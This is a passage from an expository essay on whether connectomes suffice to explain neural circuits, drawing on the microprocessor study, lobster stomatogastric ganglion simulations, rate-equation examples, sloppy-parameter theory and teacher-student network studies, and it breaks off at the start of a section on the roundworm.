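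The premise that brains are no easier to understand than the chip is therefore too broad. The chip is easier to simulate because it is small and its transistors are predictable. But having only one type of transistor may make it harder to interpret, because a transistor's appearance gives no clue to its role, whereas a neuron's shape and transmitter often do. Brains are probably harder to understand in most respects and easier in a few, and this will vary by circuit. More connectome data could well explain a small circuit whose task and cell types researchers already know. For a region where they know neither, the microprocessor study is a reasonable warning that more data may not be enough.

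### Artificial neural networks are also fully known

A commenter on the same blog noted that if the chip had been running a neural network that recognised cats, losing one transistor could have affected every simulated neuron, because the processor computes them one at a time. The network is more like a brain than the processor is.

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Researchers can read every weight and can record or change any unit, so the missing-information argument does not apply. But nobody chose the weights by hand, so researchers have no engineers' conventions to rely on, and in this respect the network is more like a brain than a chip.

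Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by noting that a programmer can define and train an object-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code that students understand. The trained network, however, has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that although they could inspect every weight, they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

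They think the reason is that some abilities have no short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Recognising objects may be even harder to summarise, because it depends on a vast number of particular facts about the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, which nobody could work out from general principles. If a network or a brain stores such facts in its connections, a complete account of how it works will be about as long as the list of facts.

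This would make the interpretation argument strong for some parts of the brain and weak for others. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. The circuit that turns eye velocity into eye position would presumably also qualify. For the rest of the brain, they suggest studying development and learning, since the rules for these may be compact even if the results are not. They want connectomics to focus more on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, than on the exact connections between individual neurons, which are probably learned. This advice suits a mammal's cortex better than a fly's brain, where the relative numbers of synapses between cell types vary little from one map to the next.

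Lillicrap and Kording's argument does not rule out incomplete but useful explanations. A description that leaves out the balloons could still correctly explain how a network finds the edges of objects. They accept that such simplified models can be interesting, but doubt that any could perform a complex task.

Training also sometimes produces a simpler system than one would expect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network appears for a long time to be only memorising its training examples, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. By several measures the network becomes less complex as this happens, as if a compact method had replaced the stored examples. So a trained system can contain an algorithm short enough to describe, at least for some tasks. The same paper calls the study of networks' internal workings "pre-paradigmatic",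 meaning that researchers have many findings but little agreement on the concepts that should organise them. They lack this agreement even though they have better access to networks than any neuroscientist has had to a brain.

### Simulating a circuit and explaining it

Jain and Lichtman's proposed tests for understanding a brain circuit include simulating its activity and predicting the effects of damage. By those two tests, Jonas and Kording understood the 6502 before they analysed anything, because they had a perfect simulator. But they could not have learned from the simulator alone that the chip contained an adder.

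Engineers who test AI systems on chips have faced the same difference. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HWRE-Bench* that a correct netlist already reproduces a chip's behaviour on every clock cycle, so an AI system that merely copied the netlist would pass any test of whether its model matched the chip. In one case study, a language model turned the layout of a small chip into an exact model in less than ten minutes, and identified steps of the calculation along the way, such as finding the largest value. This task would not qualify for Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, because a copy would have done as well. Their tasks require something the netlist does not contain, such as software to operate an undocumented device or a version of the design with different parameters.

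Even then, success can come without much understanding of the structure. One task gave the AI system a circuit's specification and asked it to find eight planted faults. Under the original instructions, the system used a third of its actions to analyse the netlist. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions, it used only 2 per cent for this, and instead wrote its own model from the specification and compared the circuit's behaviour with the model's. It passed six of nine runs before the change and three of five after it, but these are too few runs to show a difference.

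*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which discusses Jonas and Kording's study, proposes that an account of a circuit should preserve how the circuit computes its function as well as the relation between its inputs and outputs. Its example is the fast Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies in a signal through a particular pattern of intermediate sums. A different circuit could find the same frequencies by other steps, so it would match the original's behaviour without explaining how the original works.

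Some evidence suggests that a good description is useful even when a perfect simulation exists. Efe and colleagues took 42 versions of one small circuit, ranging from the raw netlist to the designer's own code, and proved that they all behaved identically. They then asked a language model 19 questions about what the circuit would do. It answered 44 per cent correctly when it read versions close to the netlist, and between 82 and 87 per cent when it read versions with at least 40 per cent of the logical operators removed. The test covered only one circuit and one model, and nobody has run a comparable test with descriptions of a brain circuit.

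## What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome lacks most of the rules that let an engineer simulate a chip from its netlist. Kyllmann and Keesey list what it omits: the strength of connections, the excitability of neurons, gap junctions, neuromodulators, plasticity (changes in synapses through use), the influence of cells other than neurons, and the animal's current state. Hardly anyone disputes the list, but people disagree about how much each item matters. They also disagree about whether researchers could recover each item from dead tissue, using better images or measurements of which genes each cell uses, or would have to record from living cells.

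Much of the evidence comes from a circuit in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. It is small enough that biologists worked out its wiring with electrodes decades before anyone mapped a fly brain, and its output is easy to measure.

### A rhythm from about ten neurons

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons, about 27 in a crab, that drives the stomach muscles. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, runs continuously and moves the rear part of the stomach. In 99 American lobsters studied for *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), the rhythm repeated about every one and a half seconds on average.

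A single neuron called AB sets the pace, because it fires in bursts without needing input. Gap junctions connect it to two PD neurons, so all three burst together. While they fire, they inhibit one LP neuron and between five and eight PY neurons. When the burst ends, release from inhibition itself makes these cells fire. LP fires first, because most of its inhibition comes from AB, whose synapses act and wear off quickly. The PY neurons fire later, because most of their inhibition comes from PD through slower synapses. The neurons therefore always fire in the order PD, LP, PY, and then the pacemaker bursts again.

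A map of the synapses would show which cells connect, but not three facts that the rhythm depends on: AB bursts by itself, inhibited cells rebound, and one kind of inhibition outlasts the other. The PD neurons release acetylcholine, which generally excites in the fly but inhibits in this circuit, so anyone who applied the fly's rule to a lobster would also mistake these inhibitory synapses for excitatory ones.

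### Nine circuits that fit the same recordings

In the early 1980s, Judith Eisen and Eve Marder recorded from AB, PD and LP in a spiny lobster to find out how the cells connect. In *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015), Marder recalls realising "to our horror" that nine circuits were consistent with the recordings. For example, AB showed inhibition whenever LP fired. LP might have inhibited AB directly, or inhibited PD, with the effect spreading to AB through the gap junctions.

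Eisen and Marder settled the question by killing identified neurons with light, singly or in pairs, and recording from the rest. If LP acted on AB directly, its effect should have survived the loss of the PD neurons. They found that LP connects to AB only through PD. According to Marder, all nine circuits might look equivalent to a first approximation, but knowing the real one matters for understanding how LP regulates the pacemaker's bursts.

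A connectome like the fly's, which omits gap junctions, would have led to a different mistake. It would have shown correctly that LP makes no synapse onto AB, but a reader could easily have concluded that LP has no influence on AB.

Gap junctions matter in the worm too. The sensory neurons that detect a touch on the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 kinds of neuron. When biologists killed the possible targets with a laser, only one kind was essential for moving away from the touch, and the sensory neurons reach it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. Another sensory neuron makes the worm avoid a certain pheromone through its chemical synapses, but promotes the opposite behaviour, gathering with other worms, through its gap junctions.

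Better images should reveal most gap junctions, since they are physical structures. Dorkenwald and colleagues left them out of their fly map and expected that identifying them would require higher-resolution images. *The components of an electrical synapse as revealed by expansion microscopy* (Cárdenas-García, Ijaz and Pereda, 2024) describes the structure of single contacts on a large zebrafish neuron, imaged by swelling the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. But an image of a gap junction may not show how much current it passes at a given moment. In the retina, for instance, dopamine closes certain gap junctions around dawn as the eye switches to day vision.

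### The same synapses with different neurons

Ion channels are proteins that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. A neuron's mix of channel types determines whether it stays silent, fires steadily or bursts, and how strongly it rebounds after being inhibited. Experimenters used a computer that imitated synapses to link two living neurons from the stomatogastric ganglion that do not normally connect. Each neuron inhibited the other, and the two took turns firing. Changing the amount of a single membrane current, without changing the connections, greatly altered how long each cycle took.

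Prinz and colleagues tested how precisely such quantities have to be set. They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model cells, one standing for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They had five versions of each of the first two cells and six of the third, with different amounts of eight membrane currents. Seven synapses joined the cells. Each of the three synapses onto PY could have any of six strengths, and each of the other four could have any of five, ranging from zero to a level that almost fixed the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits was therefore

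(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them, which took several months.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which a circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than the third-lowest setting in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

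Biologists call this degeneracy, where different circuits or parameter values produce the same function. It persisted when the researchers narrowed the target further, to the behaviour of one successful circuit. They found 633 circuits that matched it to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, yet the strengths of most synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum across these circuits.

The opposite result is more worrying for anyone trying to infer function from wiring. The paper shows five circuits with identical synapses but different cells. In the first, LP fired continuously and the other cells fell silent. The second produced irregular bursts, and in the third the PY cell fired only every other cycle. The fourth produced its bursts in the wrong order, and the fifth produced a normal-looking rhythm. A connectome that recorded the exact strength of every synapse would have been the same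 for all five.

These were models, so they show what could work but not how lobsters are built. Some of the successful circuits also differed in their wiring, because a synapse with a strength of zero is effectively missing. A connectome would tell those circuits apart. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can settle the matter.

Measurements from animals support part of the conclusion. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which the amount of a particular current in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. In 2006 Marder's laboratory reported two- to fourfold differences between crabs in three potassium currents of the LP neuron. This much variation in real neurons is well established, but it is harder to show that the variations compensate for one another in each animal, as they would have to for the rhythm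 to stay normal.

The neurons' own properties may also matter more than the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 model circuits with different parameters but similar rhythms. The rhythms tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' ion channels. If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for connectomics, because images reveal more about synapses than about ion channels.

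Gene expression, meaning which genes a cell is using, can partly fill the gap. According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), it predicts a neuron's electrical behavior, even among closely related types of inhibitory cell. It would probably be enough to distinguish a bursting neuron from a steadily firing one, but the severalfold differences between two animals' LP neurons are harder to predict.

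### Chemicals that change the circuit

Many neuromodulators are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The worm has more than a hundred of them. A neuron may release a modulator near a synapse, but the chemical can drift well beyond it, and some modulators arrive in the blood as hormones. An electron microscope therefore can't show which cells a modulator affects. (The same is true of extrasynaptic signalling generally, which researchers have measured directly in the worm.)

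In the stomatogastric ganglion, every neuron and every synapse can be modulated. Some synapses that are visible in the anatomy have no effect until a modulator strengthens them. A modulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, speed up a rhythm, shift the timing of its parts or stop it altogether. The ganglion's other main rhythm, which drives the teeth inside the stomach, appears only when neurons elsewhere supply the right modulators. Some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to this one. The cells that produce the two rhythms are densely connected, although textbook diagrams show them as separate circuits. Which circuit a neuron belongs to depends partly on the chemicals around it.

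Seeing a neuron switch rhythms doesn't reveal what caused the switch. Marder describes a five-neuron model in which a fast pair and a slow pair compete to set the rhythm of the fifth neuron, which lies between them. Three changes, two to chemical synapses and one to gap junctions, altered the circuit's activity in almost the same way.

Gene expression can show which cells make a modulator and which carry receptors for it, and so which cells it might affect, but not how much of it is present at a given moment. Kording and colleagues accept that a static snapshot will not reveal this. They suggest predicting how a neuron would behave under each of several chemical conditions. This would be useful, but someone would still have to find out which condition the animal was in.

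### Necessary, and only a starting point

Marder, who has worked on this circuit for decades, considers a wiring diagram "absolutely necessary" for understanding a circuit's dynamics, because without one a researcher would struggle even to guess that parallel routes exist. But Marder also considers it "only a starting point", since the same diagram is compatible with many kinds of activity. Like Kyllmann and Keesey, Marder expects connectomes to supply hypotheses for experiments to test. The worm's history fits this view, since biologists used the diagram to choose which cells to kill in order to find the touch circuit, but their early guesses about how signals flowed through it were largely wrong.

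Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, goes further and calls the connectome "probably not even necessary" for explaining cognition. Part of the argument is that biology has many examples of one circuit performing several functions and of different circuits performing the same function. These examples rule out a simple mapping from wiring to function, but wiring can still limit which functions are possible. In the simulations by Prinz and colleagues, a strong synapse from LP to PY nearly ruled out a normal rhythm, and a map with good estimates of synapse strength could reveal such a synapse. However, simulations of a circuit that controls a lobster's stomach are weak evidence about minds, which are Gomez-Marin's main concern.

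### Estimating strength from size and number

The strength of a connection is the size of the voltage change in the receiving neuron when the sending neuron fires once. It depends on how many synapses the connection has, how reliably each one releases transmitter, how many receptors the receiving neuron has at each one, and where on that neuron the synapses are. Defenders of connectomics can reply that images already show some of these factors, and that cell type narrows down much of the rest.

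In mammalian cortex, the number of synapses in a connection is a poor guide to its strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* discusses recordings from pairs of connected neurons in a deep layer of rat cortex. The strength of these connections varied 20-fold and correlated only weakly with the number and position of their synapses. The experimenters' simulations suggested that the variation came from differences in how readily the synapses released transmitter. However, their staining hid the detail needed to measure each synapse, so differences in synapse size may also have contributed.

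A synapse's size helps predict its strength. For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), researchers recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to examine every apparent contact between them. Strength increased linearly with size. The average synapse also had at least 2.7 sites for releasing transmitter, so one entry in a connectome's table can represent several functional units. These results cover one class of neuron in one region. Kording and colleagues are more cautious about synapses in general. They write that size and cell type together predict a substantial fraction of the variation in strength for some classes of synapse, but that synapses that look alike can behave differently.

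Counting works better in the fly, where synapses vary less in size. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* (Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona, 2022) found that in fly larvae the number of synapses in a connection accurately predicts their total area. Both measures are anatomical, but *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* provides evidence closer to function. It concludes that systematic differences in the strength of connections between the neurons that detect smells and the neurons they signal to arise largely from the number of synapses.

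One stage further along the fly's smell pathway, the response to a single spike is roughly proportional to the number of synapses divided by the surface area of the receiving cell. The exceptions mostly involve synapses onto the receiving cell's axon instead of its dendrites, and models that treat the two parts separately fit the recordings better. A connectome contains all the anatomy needed for that correction. But these connections all use acetylcholine, and the same rule may not hold for inhibitory synapses.

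There is less evidence beyond such well-studied pathways. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* says there is "very limited" support for treating connections with more synapses as more important. The paper therefore examines which connections recur across three brain hemispheres. A connection of more than ten synapses between two cell types had a better than 90 per cent chance of reappearing. A connection that recurs so reliably probably does something, although the worm's touch circuit is a reason not to ignore connections with fewer synapses.

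Cell type can help researchers estimate the strength of a connection. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* reports that typical strength in rodent cortex differs considerably from one pair of cell types to another. Researchers could measure a sample of connections for each pair of types and apply the average to the rest. They would have to standardise their methods, because temperature and calcium concentration both affect how readily a synapse releases transmitter, and laboratories have used different values.

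The stomach circuit exposes a weakness in this plan. A strong current in one animal may make up for a weak synapse, so averaging each quantity separately across animals could produce a combination that no animal with a working circuit has. This may be a smaller problem in circuits that depend less on exact timing.

### What a snapshot cannot contain

Plasticity is only partly visible in anatomy. If learning has enlarged a synapse, a good image will show its size, but not the rule by which it grew or how the next experience will change it. No one can map the same brain before and after learning, because mapping destroys it. Synapses also strengthen or weaken briefly when a neuron fires several times in quick succession. Molecular details may eventually help predict these brief changes, but for now predicting them requires recordings from living cells.

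Glia are the nervous system's non-neuronal cells. Kyllmann and Keesey note that one kind, the astrocyte, exchanges signals with neurons and regulates transmission at synapses, and they argue that future maps should include glia. Electron microscope images already show glia, so tracing their shapes mostly requires more work, but their chemical signals have to be measured in living tissue. It is unclear how much data on these signals would change predictions about a particular circuit.

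A wiring diagram also leaves out the activity already under way in a circuit. This hardly matters for a circuit that settles into the same rhythm from any starting point, and Prinz and colleagues let each simulation run for three seconds before analysing it. But one of their model PY neurons was silent until it received a burst of inhibition, after which it fired indefinitely, even though its channels and connections had not changed. Predicting what that cell will do next requires knowing what happened to it earlier, which images of dead tissue do not record.

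### Learning to read physiology from tissue

Kording, who co-authored the microprocessor study, and his colleagues propose using machine learning to recover as many of the missing quantities as possible. The group includes people who build and simulate connectomes. Researchers would stimulate and record from pieces of living tissue, then image the same pieces in enough detail to show their structure and molecules. A model trained on the paired recordings and images would learn to predict physiological parameters from images, with a range of uncertainty for each. Researchers could then apply it to tissue that nobody had recorded from.

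The imaging half already exists on a small scale. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, researchers expanded a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold, traced its neurons with a light microscope and located particular molecules in the same sample. The original piece was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The main obstacle is the paired recordings. Kording and colleagues estimate that a useful model would need measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several experimental conditions, and no such collection exists. They argue that collecting these measurements is feasible because the model has to learn only how the parts behave, which doesn't require recording from every circuit.

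Marder warned in 2015 that models become "more wrong" as they become more realistic, because each added detail brings its own approximations. Reporting the uncertainty of each parameter only partly addresses this problem. In the lobster simulations, every individual value was plausible, but nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed the strict test. A model that predicted each parameter separately could also produce combinations that fail, unless it learned which values occur together.

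Kording and colleagues suggest testing the method first on the retina, where experimenters can control the incoming light and record the outgoing spikes, and already know most of the cell types. They write that if the method cannot produce working models even there, "the program fails". They also suggest testing whether adding molecular data for the worm improves on predictions from its connectome alone.

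## How one wiring diagram can support different activity

In the lobster simulations, five circuits with identical synapses behaved in five different ways. Each model cell had eight membrane currents, so it is hard to see why the behaviour changed. A much simpler equation, which theorists use for networks of any size, produces the same effect and shows where information from a connectome enters the equation.

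### The rate equation

The equation describes each neuron by one number, its activity r, which usually stands for how often the neuron fires. For neuron i, it reads

τᵢ · drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(gᵢ · (Σⱼ sᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + Iᵢ − θᵢ))

The term −rᵢ makes activity fade when nothing sustains it. The sum covers every neuron j that connects to neuron i. Each contributes its activity multiplied by the sign of the connection (+1 or −1), the number of synapses and the strength of one synapse. The equation then adds any input from outside the circuit, subtracts a threshold, and multiplies the result by the neuron's gain, which measures how strongly the neuron responds. The function f keeps activity between zero and a maximum. The time constant τ sets how slowly activity changes.

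| Quantity | Symbol | Does a connectome supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses (zero if the neurons don't connect) | n | Yes |
| Sign | s | Often, from the predicted transmitter |
| Strength of one synapse | w | No, though its size gives a clue |
| Gain | g | No |
| Threshold | θ | No |
| Time constant | τ | No |
| Input from outside the circuit | I | No |

In a network of 1,000 neurons that each receive connections from 100 others, the connectome supplies 100,000 synapse counts but leaves 3,000 properties of neurons and up to 100,000 synapse strengths unknown. Modellers usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that all neurons of one type are alike. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to model 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections with 734 unknowns.

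### Two neurons that can be a relay, a memory or a switch

Suppose two neurons excite each other through 10 synapses each. Both have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a gain of 1 and a threshold of zero, and they start with the same low activity r. Once any outside input has ended, and while activity is below its maximum, the equation becomes

10 ms · dr/dt = −r + 10w · r = −(1 − 10w) · r

The feedback, 10w, is how much of its activity the pair returns to itself. If the feedback is less than 1, activity fades with a time constant of 10 ms / (1 − 10w), the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. If the feedback is more than 1, activity grows.

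| Strength of one synapse | Feedback | What the shared activity does | The pair acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | Fades with a time constant of 50 ms | A relay |
| 0.099 | 0.99 | Fades with a time constant of 1 second | A short memory |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | Grows until it saturates | A switch |

The relay amplifies a steady input fivefold and goes quiet soon after the input stops. The memory stays active long after a brief input ends. In the switch, even a small input drives both neurons to their maximum, where they stay until something inhibits them. A connectome would contain the same two rows for all three pairs.

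The threshold also affects how the switch behaves. If activity has a maximum of 1 and each neuron in the switch has a threshold of 0.05, shared activity below 0.5 fades away and activity above 0.5 climbs to the maximum. The pair now stays active after a strong input but not after a weak one. *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* describes this behaviour in a single model neuron that excites itself, and calls such feedback the key component of most circuit models of persistent activity. Synapses that strengthen with use can have a similar effect. For example, the network in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses* has one stable state with low activity and another with high activity.

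The closer the feedback is to 1, the more accurately someone would need to know the synapse strength. In the memory pair, raising the strength by half a per cent doubles the time constant to about 2 seconds. If the strength were only 0.02, doubling it would change the time constant from 12.5 to about 17 milliseconds, which might not matter. A rough estimate from anatomy could therefore be good enough for a circuit with weak feedback but useless for one that stores information by keeping its feedback close to 1.

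Anyone who simulates a whole connectome has to make the same choice about the overall strength of the connections. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, ran a version of the rate equation on 2,825 neurons from a fly larva, without fitting any neuron's properties. The number that measures the strongest feedback in a table of connections is 10 for the pair above and was 296.6 for the larva. Therianos scaled all the larva's connections down until it was 0.99, just on the side of the boundary where activity fades, but the wiring gives no reason to choose 0.99 over 0.8 or 1.1. Therianos does not claim that the simulated activity matches a living larva's.

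### Stiff and soft directions

Some unknowns matter more than others. If the two connections in the memory pair have strengths w₁ and w₂, the time constant of the pair's activity is 10 ms / (1 − 10√(w₁w₂)), which depends only on the product of the strengths. Doubling one strength from 0.099 to 0.198 and halving the other to 0.0495 therefore leaves the time constant at 1 second, but raising both by 2 per cent turns the memory into a switch.

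Theorists call a combination of parameters stiff if a small change in it greatly alters what the model does, and soft or sloppy if even a large change makes little difference. In the pair, raising both strengths together changes a stiff combination, and raising one while lowering the other to compensate changes a soft one, though neither strength is stiff or soft by itself.

To find these directions in a larger model, researchers define a cost C that measures how badly the model fits the data, and find the parameter values p that make it smallest. They then work out how sharply the cost rises around that point, using the table of second derivatives

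Hₘₙ = ∂²C / ∂pₘ∂pₙ

Each eigenvector of this table is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the cost function curves in that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are soft.

The idea became popular through models of chemical signalling inside cells. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, researchers fitted 59 parameters to 68 measurements and found many combinations of parameters that they could change with no perceptible effect. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) reports the same pattern in sixteen published models, where the data determined many combinations a thousand times less well than the best-determined one. At least some models of brain activity show a similar pattern. In *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response*, researchers fitted models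 to spontaneous activity in rat cortex and found that a few combinations of parameters strongly affected the models' behaviour, while most had little effect.

A model can make reliable predictions even when most of its parameters are uncertain, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate a connectome. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) explains that the parameter values that fit the data differ mainly along soft directions, which are combinations of parameter changes that hardly affect the output. Simulating a brain therefore doesn't require measuring every gain and threshold, but it does require determining the stiff combinations, which strongly affect the output, and a connectome alone may not be enough to do that.

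### A student network with the teacher's wiring

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of simulated networks to study how much information beyond the wiring is needed to predict a network's activity. (*Nature Neuroscience* published the full paper that year as *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.) One network, the teacher, stands in for a brain. The other, the student, has the same connections, but its neurons start with different gains, thresholds and other properties. The researchers adjust those properties until the student matches something about the teacher, then check whether the rest of the student's activity matches too.

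Students that matched the teacher's performance on a task often didn't match its activity. For example, if the memory pair's task is to hold activity with a time constant of 1 second, a student with strengths of 0.198 and 0.0495 performs as well as a teacher with two strengths of 0.099. But one of the student's neurons is twice as active as the other, while the teacher's two neurons are equally active.

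Training the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons removed much of the ambiguity. The student's other neurons then resembled the teacher's too. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested this on several teachers, two of which had wiring from real flies. One used a larva's motor neurons and the neurons that drive them, and the other used an adult's head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing. They report that the student predicted unrecorded neurons "well above chance". That is a modest standard, and the activity came from simulated teachers rather than living flies. The tests show that a few recordings can be enough for such predictions if a fly's neurons behave like the model's.

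The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up the network's activity. If the activity of 1,000 neurons always rises and falls together, it has one dimension.

A simplified network shows why size might not matter. Suppose that all its neurons have the same time constant, and that the total strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is aᵢbⱼ. Every neuron then receives the same signal, S = Σ bⱼrⱼ, multiplied by its own value of a. Without thresholds, saturation or outside input, the rate equation gives

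τ · dS/dt = −(1 − G) · S, where G = Σ gᵢaᵢbᵢ

A network of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 unknown gains, but how quickly the signal fades depends on them only through the single sum G. This sum is a stiff combination, and any change to the gains that preserves it is soft with respect to timing. After a brief initial period, every neuron's activity fades at the same rate as S, so recording one active neuron is enough to determine G and the timing of all the others, even in a network of a million neurons. The size of each unrecorded neuron's response would remain uncertain because it also depends on that neuron's own gain.

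With several shared signals, one neuron usually shows only a mixture of them, so an experimenter has to record more neurons to tell the signals apart. The choice of neurons also matters. In the simplified network, a neuron whose a is zero never receives the signal, so recording it would not help. With Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, an experimenter can rank neurons by how much recording each one would improve predictions about the others.

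Whether a few recordings are enough depends on the animal. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that recorded activity has roughly 30 dimensions in the worm and hundreds in the zebrafish. For mice, its extrapolations range from about 10,000 to about a million. These figures depend on how long the recordings lasted and how varied the animal's behaviour was. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) points out that an experiment captures only the activity patterns that occur while it is running. So recordings that are enough for an animal watching simple stimuli may not be enough for the same animal looking for food.

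### Fitting activity without the wiring

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also tried students without the teacher's wiring, and these failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. In the simplified network, recording one neuron would still reveal how fast the signal fades. But without the values of a, nobody could tell whether another neuron responds to the signal strongly, weakly or not at all.

A model built without the wiring diagram can also match the recorded neurons very well and still be wrong about how the circuit works. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. The first, a line attractor, holds the running total through feedback with a strength very close to 1, like the memory pair. The second, a feedforward chain, holds it by passing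 activity from one stage to the next, without feedback. The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model to the recordings.

Both fits were excellent, and both models looked like line attractors, but this was the wrong mechanism for the chain. The fitted model had only five internal variables, too few to form a long chain, so it could produce slow activity only through strong feedback. If each stage were a single neuron, the mistake would be clear from a connectome, which would contain no loops. But the stages can also be patterns spread across many neurons, which makes the chain much harder to see.

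In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's tests, the student had detailed wiring and a few recordings. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used nearly the opposite, recordings from every neuron but only a list of which connections exist. The test circuit simulated part of a zebrafish larva's brain, with 36 units that turn visual motion into swimming commands. A language model wrote and repeatedly improved programs that predicted the units' activity.

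Without the wiring diagram, the best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the kinds of visual motion used in training, but it did much worse on a kind that was not. The program had largely missed the real inputs to one group of neurons and relied instead on connections within the group, which do not exist in the simulated fish.

The researchers then supplied the list of connections, without saying which were excitatory or inhibitory or how strong they were. The best program now worked well on the new kind of motion, and it recovered the connections' signs and relative strengths. Its error in these effective connections was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's. The wiring may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions also described how the circuit was organised and what its inputs did. Lueckmann and colleagues also had clean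 recordings of every unit and exact knowledge of what the fish saw, and no one has either for a real brain. Still, the result suggests that good recordings can make up for missing synapse strengths if researchers know which neurons connect.

### When the model is the wrong kind

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network has the same wiring as its teacher and obeys the same kind of equation, so the two differ only in their parameter values. A real connectome lacks some synapses and usually all gap junctions, and real neurons are more complicated than the rate equation. Kyllmann and Keesey note that simple spiking models treat each neuron as a single point and ignore how its dendrites combine their inputs. They think this limits such models to predicting the activity of populations, not single cells. If the same is true of rate models, predictions for individual unrecorded neurons will be less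 accurate in a real brain than in the teacher-student simulation.

The theory also depends on which quantities are unknown. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's examples are properties of whole neurons, such as gain. If the strength per synapse also varied unpredictably from one connection to the next, a and b in the simplified network would be uncertain too, and its problem would start to resemble the one with unknown wiring.

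With the wrong kind of model, a good fit can be misleading even if the wiring is correct. Suppose a real pair of neurons has weak synapses between them, and their activity lasts for 1 second because a slow ion current keeps each cell active. A modeller who assumes a time constant of 10 milliseconds will fit a synapse strength of 0.099 and reproduce the fading activity. The model then predicts that cutting the synapses would shorten the activity's time constant to 10 milliseconds, but it would hardly change in the real neurons. Cutting the synapses would therefore reveal the error, while more recordings of the same fading activity would not. Qian and colleagues also favour testing such models by intervening directly in a circuit's activity, and Lueckmann and colleagues recommend testing them on new kinds of stimulus or on the effects of an intervention.

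Neuromodulators cause a related problem by changing the parameters while the wiring stays the same. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons with very different properties can behave alike and then respond very differently to the same change. The memory pair does this too. Its time constant is 1 second whether the two strengths are 0.099 and 0.099 or 0.198 and 0.0495. If a chemical adds 0.0009 to the strength of every synapse, the equal pair's time constant rises to 10 seconds, but the unequal pair becomes a switch. Someone who had measured only the time constant beforehand could not have predicted which would happen.

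## The roundworm: predicted and measured signals compared

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used simulated brains as teachers because they needed to know both a network's wiring and the activity of all its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the living animal for which researchers come closest to knowing both. Its neurons have individual names and its wiring varies little between animals, so researchers can combine a connectome from one worm with recordings from others. Since 2023 they have also had measurements of how activating one neuron affects most of the others in the worm's head.

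### Four decades with a map

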